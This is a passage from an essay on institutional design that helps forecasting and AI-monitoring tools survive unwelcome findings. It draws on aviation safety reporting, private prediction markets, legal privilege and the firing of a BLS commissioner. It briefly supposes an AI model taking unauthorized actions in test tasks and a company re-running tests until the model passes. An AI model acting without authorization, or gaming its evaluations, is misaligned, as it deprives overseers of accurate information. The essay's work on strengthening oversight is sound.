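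On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said he believed the numbers were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that he offered no evidence.

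Revisions this large are unusual, but revising is routine. The bureau publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then updates it as more replies arrive. Later data also supported the bad news. In September the bureau revised its June figure, first reported as a gain of 147,000 jobs, to a loss of 13,000. The dismissal therefore didn't stop the staff from publishing figures the president would dislike.

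McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early. The bureau got more protection from the need for Senate approval of her successor. Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at a conservative think tank who had criticized the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after Republican senators expressed doubts. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to approve Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015. Matsumoto had been working at the White House when Trump chose him, but Mutikani suggests the appointment could ease concerns about trust in the figures.

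The bureau was also losing staff. Heckman (2026) reports in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* that cuts had hit it and the Census Bureau hard, and that experts expected it would take time to replace the lost expertise. Many other agencies lost staff in the same period, so the cuts may have had nothing to do with the jobs report. But a smaller staff could make the first estimates less accurate and the revisions larger. A future president could then cite those revisions as evidence that the bureau is unreliable.

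## Design choices that help an unwelcome tool survive

The people who set up a forecaster or a monitor can't make its findings welcome, but they can reduce the harm that an unwelcome finding does (L in the leader's calculation), raise the penalty for dropping the tool (P), or let somebody with less to fear decide whether to keep it.

The table ranks eight design choices by the strength of the evidence that they work. "Analogy" means that the evidence comes from fields other than forecasting, auditing and AI monitoring, mostly aviation. The ranking is a rough judgement, and a choice near the bottom may still matter a great deal, because several of them have never been properly tested.

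| Rank | Choice | What it changes | Best evidence | Direct or analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An owner outside the unit being judged | Whose calculation decides | Budget offices, Brazil's audit bodies, aviation reports | Direct for governments, analogy for companies |
| 2 | No-punishment terms | L, for people who report | Pilots refused to take part without them; one airline's before-and-after figures | Analogy |
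| 3 | Protection of contributors | L, for people who supply bad news | Laboratory experiments, and proofs about the cost | Direct for markets |
| 4 | Legal protection for written records | L, if findings reach a court | Interviews about cyberattacks; airlines' behaviour | Analogy |
| 5 | Thresholds fixed in advance | The leader's room to dismiss a finding | One airline's experience | Analogy |
| 6 | A duty to answer | The cost of ignoring a finding | Opinions of 25 US officials | Direct, but untested |
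| 7 | Outside questions first | q, the chance of an unwelcome finding | A few corporate markets | Direct, but weak |
| 8 | Leaders see results first, with a fixed date for release | L and P | Official statistics, software flaws | Analogy |

### An owner with less to fear

A head of sales loses something when a forecast shows that the sales plan is unrealistic, but an audit committee doesn't. In the first section's starting case, the leader lost $0.2m a year by keeping the tool. An owner with the same share of the benefit and the same costs, but nothing to lose from the findings, would gain $0.4m a year. A champion may also want to keep the tool, but organizations often drop it when the champion leaves, whereas an office with its own budget can appoint a new head.

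In government, some euro countries' forecasts were less biased after they set up independent forecasters, and Brazil's auditors have kept their Alice tool for about ten years. In aviation, similar programmes had two different owners. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed in Virginia, killing 92 people. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, United Airlines had reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it didn't know what to do with the information.

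The FAA, which regulates American aviation and punishes people who break its rules, started a programme for reporting safety problems in 1975. Most aviation organizations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that these organizations had helped with an earlier FAA study of near-collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. The major organizations then agreed to recommend the system to their members. The system passed a million reports in 2012 and received 94,302 in 2017.

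NASA may not deserve all the credit, because the FAA also promised immunity and anonymity to people who filed reports, and agreed to remove the names of airlines and aircraft models from the database.

Separate ownership didn't fully protect NASA's reporting system. The FAA still paid for part of it, and in 1979 the agency's head announced a plan to end the immunity, which the FAA believed was interfering with enforcement. Pilots' groups objected, a congressional subcommittee took an interest, and the FAA modified its plan. Without those allies, people might not have wanted to use the system.

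An outside owner can also lose its staff, as Hungary's fiscal council did, or hand the tool back, as the National Intelligence Council did with the classified prediction market. And it may understand the work less well. An office outside the product team could have trouble telling which of 2,000 reported bugs threatens the launch.

### How pilots came to accept monitoring

Airlines' flight-data monitoring resembles AI monitoring in some ways. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed and rate of descent. Software searches them for "events", which the FAA's guidance defines by predetermined values of those measurements. *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs*, from the American pilots' union ALPA, says that an analyst reviews the flagged event and that a designated union pilot gets involved if the airline wants to know more. The data the software analyses don't identify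 the crew.

A flagged event can have an innocent explanation. An aircraft may descend unusually fast because air traffic control told the pilots to, so the airline needs pilots who are willing to explain what happened.

American airlines were slow to adopt such monitoring, which many foreign airlines had already adopted voluntarily. Lopez reported that pilots and executives worried that regulators would use the data to prosecute them and that lawyers would use it to establish liability after an accident. The FAA began a trial in 1995, but airlines and pilots' associations said they wouldn't continue unless the agency wrote protection into its regulations.

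The FAA promised in its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) not to use flight data from an airline's approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline has to send the FAA combined data on trends and report each correction it makes. Only the airline sees the data on individual flights. If the airline fails to fix a problem that the data reveal, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and any data collected after that are not protected.

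*Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) describes how, from 2000 to 2004, Shanghai Airlines used flight data to punish pilots for errors such as hard landings and named the pilots in notices to the whole fleet. Pilots said as little as possible when the safety staff interviewed them. Captains let their first officers fly less often, because the airline also punished the captain for a first officer's mistake.

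In 2005 the airline introduced a "conditional nonpunitive" programme. A crew could avoid punishment for a minor or moderate error if they reported it within 48 hours, the recorder confirmed their account, and they had made no similar error in the previous 12 months. The airline still suspended and named pilots after the most severe errors. Crews filed 4 reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007.

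The flight recorder probably encouraged pilots to report their own mistakes. The software will detect a hard landing whether or not the pilot reports it, so the pilot loses very little by reporting it and avoids the threat of punishment. An AI company could offer similar protection to staff who report mistakes that its monitor is likely to catch.

The rise in reports may overstate how effective the new terms were. Reporting had become the way to avoid punishment, and many crews reported landings that turned out to be normal. The figures also come from the airline, and the manager who explained them had designed the programme. He said the rate of errors in the flight data did not go up, which counts against the fear that pilots would become careless but isn't evidence that flying became safer.

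Good evidence on whether monitoring improves safety is hard to find. In *Bucking Convention (Expanded Version)*, Rosenkrans (2008) says that American airlines with monitoring or reporting programmes had seen measurable improvements, but that until 2008 none had a robust way to compare its safety with other airlines'. The Airline Pilots, a pilots' website, cites an insurer's finding that airlines that had used flight data for over 14 years had less than half the accident rate of American carriers. Airlines that adopted monitoring early may have been more careful in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the monitoring helped.

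NASA's system has had some specific successes. Eisenbraun reports that in 1979 one of its bulletins led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in the rain. AOPA credits the system with the rule against distracting pilots at critical stages of a flight. When a committee asked about the system's benefits in 1979, pilots' and industry groups named significant ones, but the FAA's answers were mostly negative.

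Some people still don't trust the terms. A 2011 study listed in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* found that only 17% of smaller American airlines had an approved flight-data programme, and cited pilots' fear of misuse as a main reason for staying out of voluntary safety schemes. Middle managers can resist too. When Shanghai Airlines first left out a crew's names, a manager of two Boeing 737 fleets demanded to know who had made the mistake. He said he would do nothing if the crew belonged to another manager's fleet. Similarly, Hanson noticed in 2007 that front-line employees and top managers were more interested in prediction markets than the managers between them were.

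Immunity can also be too generous. NASA's system at first protected everyone involved in an incident if one person reported it. Dyer describes narrower terms in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*. Someone who reports an accidental violation within 10 days avoids a penalty but can still receive a formal finding against them, and can use this protection only once every five years. Dyer also says the system, then nearly 50 years old, was under review.

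Designers of AI tools should be more cautious about giving protection to leaders than to staff. An engineer who admits to setting up a test badly gives the company useful information. A chief executive who has seen a forecast of a 15% chance of meeting the original date, and keeps promising that date to customers, is misleading them on purpose, and aviation's rules don't protect that kind of act.

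### What anonymity costs

Removing traders' names from a prediction market may not hide who they are. Suppose five engineers see a component fail at three o'clock, and the price of a contract on an on-time launch drops at ten past. Their manager can narrow the likely traders to those five. Yagudin and colleagues note that making a market credibly anonymous takes extra work.

Researchers have looked for stronger protection using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about one person's contribution from the published results. A lower value of its parameter, ε, means more privacy. If ε is 1, changing one person's forecast can alter the probability of any result that other people see by a factor of at most about 2.7. A colleague might suspect that an engineer bet against the launch but couldn't be sure.

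Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, began by studying a single round of betting. Each person states a probability and stakes some money, and the operator pays the more accurate people out of the stakes of the less accurate. Normally the operator breaks even, so one person's profit equals everyone else's combined loss. This makes privacy impossible, because the others could pool their results and work out that person's profit. The private version adds randomness to the payments, so the operator breaks even only on average.

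The privacy also shrinks the rewards. Expected profits fall to 1 − e^(−ε) of their usual size, so someone who would normally expect to win $10 would expect $6.30 when ε is 1 and about $1 when ε is 0.1. Luck matters more too, and an employee who researched the question carefully could easily lose money. If 100 people stake $50 each and ε is 1, the paper's formula guarantees only that a payment will usually be within about $9 of its expected value.

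Markets with continuous trading are harder to keep private. The program that sets the price has to add random errors to hide each trade, and a trader can profit from those errors by buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high. Cummings and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a sponsor who wants to limit its losses has to let privacy weaken quickly as the number of trades grows.

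Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, get around this with a fee on each trade, large enough to cover what traders would gain on average from the random errors. If the designer wants the published price to stay within 5 percentage points of the true one, the fee is 5 cents on a share that pays up to $1. People then have no reason to trade unless they disagree with the price by more than about 10 points. With an extra step that lets the market grow in stages, the sponsor's expected loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many people trade.

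This works for very large markets but not for one the size of a typical company's. Google's first market had about 260 trades per question. Suppose ε is 1 and the price must be within 5 points of the true price 95% of the time. Under the formula for the basic design, 260 one-share trades could then move the price by less than 3 points in total. A price that began at 50% couldn't fall below 47%, even if every trader knew the launch would fail. The formula gives settings that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a better design might need fewer traders.

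A company that wants to protect its staff would do better with a single round of private forecasts than with a continuous market. These designs hide a person's stated probability from other participants, but not the size of their stake. The operator still sees everything, so employees who fear their managers need an operator outside the company, much as pilots needed NASA, rather than their regulator, to collect their safety reports.

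Unlike a prediction market, an AI forecaster has no traders, but it can still expose the people whose documents it reads. If it supports a 15% forecast by quoting one engineer's bug report, the chief executive can identify the engineer and blame them. The forecaster could describe the problem without naming the document, but the forecast would then be harder to check.

### Written records and lawyers

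Written findings can end up in court. If a company has an accident after its monitoring tool warned of one, the people suing will want the warning as evidence. Leaders may therefore lose more from a written finding than from a spoken one, and their lawyers may advise them to put less in writing.

The best-known study of this, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with people such as lawyers, insurers and the investigators who examine companies' computers after cyberattacks. It found that lawyers often tell investigators to write a very short report or none, to leave out recommendations, and to limit what they tell the company's own technical staff. The lawyers do this to preserve legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers, and some material it prepares for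 a lawsuit, from the other side.

After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, an outside firm investigated for the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the firm's report to the customers who were suing, because it thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. So the more a company uses a report to fix its systems, the weaker its argument for keeping the report secret.

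The argument for privilege is that people investigate more honestly when their words won't be used against them, and a company that expects to be sued over every finding may stop looking. That seems to have happened with flight data, where AVweb's *FOQA* lists civil lawsuits and public-records requests among the fears that held back monitoring. But privilege protects a report best when few people read it, and warnings about an AI agent need to reach the engineers who can fix it. Privilege also keeps evidence from injured customers, who may have no other way to prove what the company knew.

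American aviation law protects some safety data without requiring lawyers to run the investigation. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) covers information the agency receives from approved monitoring programmes. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* also limits disclosure of information from reporting programmes and safety management systems. These rules stop the FAA from giving the data to the public, but they don't necessarily stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy.

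A similar law for AI companies could limit protection to findings that the company sent to a regulator and acted on. Hiding a finding would then be riskier for the company than reporting it. The law would also keep more information from the public, so legislators would have to decide how much secrecy to accept in exchange for a better flow of warnings.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Leaders who decide what counts as a bad result only after seeing it can nearly always find a reason to call it acceptable. Setting the threshold beforehand removes that option. At Shanghai Airlines, punishments for equally serious errors had varied from manager to manager. The new programme used preset levels to decide most of the consequences. For example, a landing with a force of up to 1.4 times gravity counted as a minor error, while one at 2.0 led to suspension.

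An AI company might decide to release a model only if the model takes an unauthorized action in no more than 2 of 1,000 test tasks. The threshold is much weaker if the company can repeat the test. A model that misbehaves in 3 tasks out of 1,000 on average would still pass about 42% of the time by luck. If the company ran the test three times and kept the best result, the model would pass about 81% of the time. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

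People can also rewrite the threshold or change what counts as crossing it. Shanghai Airlines reasonably adjusted its settings in the early years because they produced too few reports. Later, it wanted to name crews for one type of error, but the pilots objected. Giving pilots a say probably made them trust the programme more, but the same process at an AI company could let a product team negotiate away a test it expects to fail. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed changes if a competitor was less careful. Anthropic's reviewers could dismiss flags as false alarms without changing a threshold.

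A partial remedy is to let threshold changes take effect only in the next quarter, and to report results under both the old and new thresholds for a while. This wouldn't stop people from distorting the measurement itself, as euro governments did with their deficit forecasts.

### A duty to answer

A leader can keep a tool running and ignore its findings. In one of the first section's examples, doing this was worth $0.1m a year more to the leader than reading them. A duty to respond to findings has to make ignoring one cost the leader more than that.

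Samotin and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Sixty percent said yes. One supporter thought the requirement would stop analysis from becoming "politicized and cherry-picked" on its way up, and another thought it was the only way to get people to invest in the tool. Opponents expected analysts to mention the forecast without taking it seriously, or to resist the tool because it was mandatory. With so few interviewees, support among similar officials could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Nobody has tested the rule.

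If leaders have to answer every forecast, answering could easily become box-ticking. At half an hour each, 1,000 answers a year would take 500 hours, and most would be useless. The requirement would work better if it covered only findings that cross a preset threshold and made leaders give their own probability. Suppose the forecaster gives each of 20 launches a 15% chance of being on time, and a leader who disagrees gives each one 60%. The forecaster expects about 3 on-time launches and the leader expects 12, so the results would make it fairly clear who was right. But leaders who dislike having a track record would resist this version most.

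Someone also has to enforce the duty to answer. Under the FAA's rule, an airline that won't act on its data can lose its legal protection. The intelligence agencies had no comparable penalty for an analyst who left out the crowd's forecast. One interviewee suggested training analysts to disagree with the forecasts, which might make them feel less pressure to agree with a forecast they have to answer.

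### Starting with harmless questions

An organization can start by forecasting outside events, such as oil prices, and forecast its own projects only once people are used to the tool. This makes unwelcome findings less likely. Koch Industries kept a prediction market on outside events for about five years.

Asking harmless questions also tends to lower the tool's value. If they were worth a tenth as much as those in the starting case, the leader's share of the benefit would be $0.05m, less than the $0.1m it costs to run the tool. The leader would close it even without feeling threatened. Hanson describes "morale markets", in which employees bet on topics they enjoy and senior managers pay no attention. These are easy to start, but they don't teach managers to use a forecast.

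One compromise is to ask about competitors, as Schwarz thought Google's second market should have done. The company could then ask about its own projects before it announces their dates. If Hanson is right that leaders mind a forecast less before they commit themselves, they are most likely to accept one at that point. No published study follows an organization through these stages, and a company could easily stop at the harmless questions. To avoid that, it could set a date for the first internal question at the start, while its leaders are still enthusiastic.

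### Who sees the result first

Leaders have less to fear from a finding if they can respond before others see it, and a fixed release date stops them from using the delay to bury it. The US government handles jobs figures in roughly this way. The government sets the publication date long in advance, and the president's economic advisers receive the figures the day before. In software security, Google's Project Zero team gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before it normally publishes the details.

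Both arrangements have weaknesses. A head start lets leaders prepare a misleading account. Britain's statistics office stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in 2017 because it thought the practice damaged public trust. A fixed date protects the number, but leaders can still fire the person responsible for it, as happened to the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Project Zero is better protected than an internal office because most of the companies whose flaws it finds can't fire its staff.

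Hanson mentions prediction market mechanisms that hide the consensus from traders and show it only to managers. But unless a date is set for releasing the consensus, managers could use such a mechanism to keep bad news from the board.

### A design for an AI company

An AI company that wanted both a forecaster and a monitor could combine these choices. A small office would run the tools and report to the board's audit committee. The committee would set the office's budget for three years and appoint its head, so the chief executive couldn't close it after a bad month. The office would choose the questions and decide which files the forecaster needs. If a manager refused access, the office would have to note the refusal in the forecast.

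Suppose the company has announced a launch for 1 March, and its rules require an answer to any forecast below 30%.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 December | The forecaster gives the launch a 15% chance of being on time. The chief executive and the product head see the result. |
| 11 December | The chief executive sends the office a probability, a decision and a short reason. |
| 31 December | The audit committee receives the forecast and the answer, or a note that there was no answer. |
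| 1 March | The office records whether the product launched and scores both probabilities. |

The board still has two months to act. With a 90-day delay like Project Zero's, it would have received the forecast on 1 March, too late to use it, so the length of the delay has to depend on the deadline.

The monitor needs a faster process, so serious alerts go to the office and the responsible team at the same time, and either can stop the agent. Reviewers who dismiss an alert give a reason, and the office rechecks a random sample of dismissals. Staff who report their own mistakes within ten days are not punished unless they acted deliberately or hid evidence. Changes to the alert threshold wait until the next quarter.

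In the first section's invented example, suppose the head start halves the leader's loss from an unwelcome finding to $1m, and the board's involvement adds an expected penalty of $0.1m for closing the tools. Keeping and using the tools is then worth +$0.2m to the leader instead of −$0.2m. Keeping but ignoring them is worth −$0.6m, because the findings reach the board without a response from the leader, who then takes the full $2m loss. Keeping and using the tools is therefore the leader's best option. A real leader's numbers could be quite different, and no company is known to have tried the whole design.

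Confidentiality and outside scrutiny conflict most directly. Engineers will report more mistakes if nothing leaves the office, but then outsiders can't tell an honest office from one that buries its findings. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a compromise in which airlines typically show the FAA their trends and planned corrections at quarterly briefings, without handing over the data. An airline with 700 reports a year can discuss trends without exposing any one pilot, but if an AI company has only one team that tests hacking ability, everyone in the company will know whose incident it was when a serious one in those tests is reported.

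The AI company could instead let an outside evaluator read the full records on its premises. The evaluator would publish only totals, such as how many transcripts the monitor searched, how many alerts it raised, how many the reviewers dismissed and how many went unanswered. If one in 20 dismissals were wrong, an evaluator who checked 60 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The engineers would have to trust one more organization, and the public would have to accept totals without seeing the cases behind them.

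The duty to answer also conflicts with the advice lawyers are likely to give, because the chief executive's written reason for keeping the 1 March date could become evidence if investors later sue. A lawyer might suggest discussing the forecast by phone, or sending it through the legal department so that the company can claim privilege, but either would keep it from people who need it. The company could instead keep legal advice in a separate document and treat the forecast and the answer as ordinary business records. Some chief executives would refuse because this leaves them more exposed. A chief executive who believes the date is realistic has less reason to refuse, because a written record of honest reasons can also help the defence.
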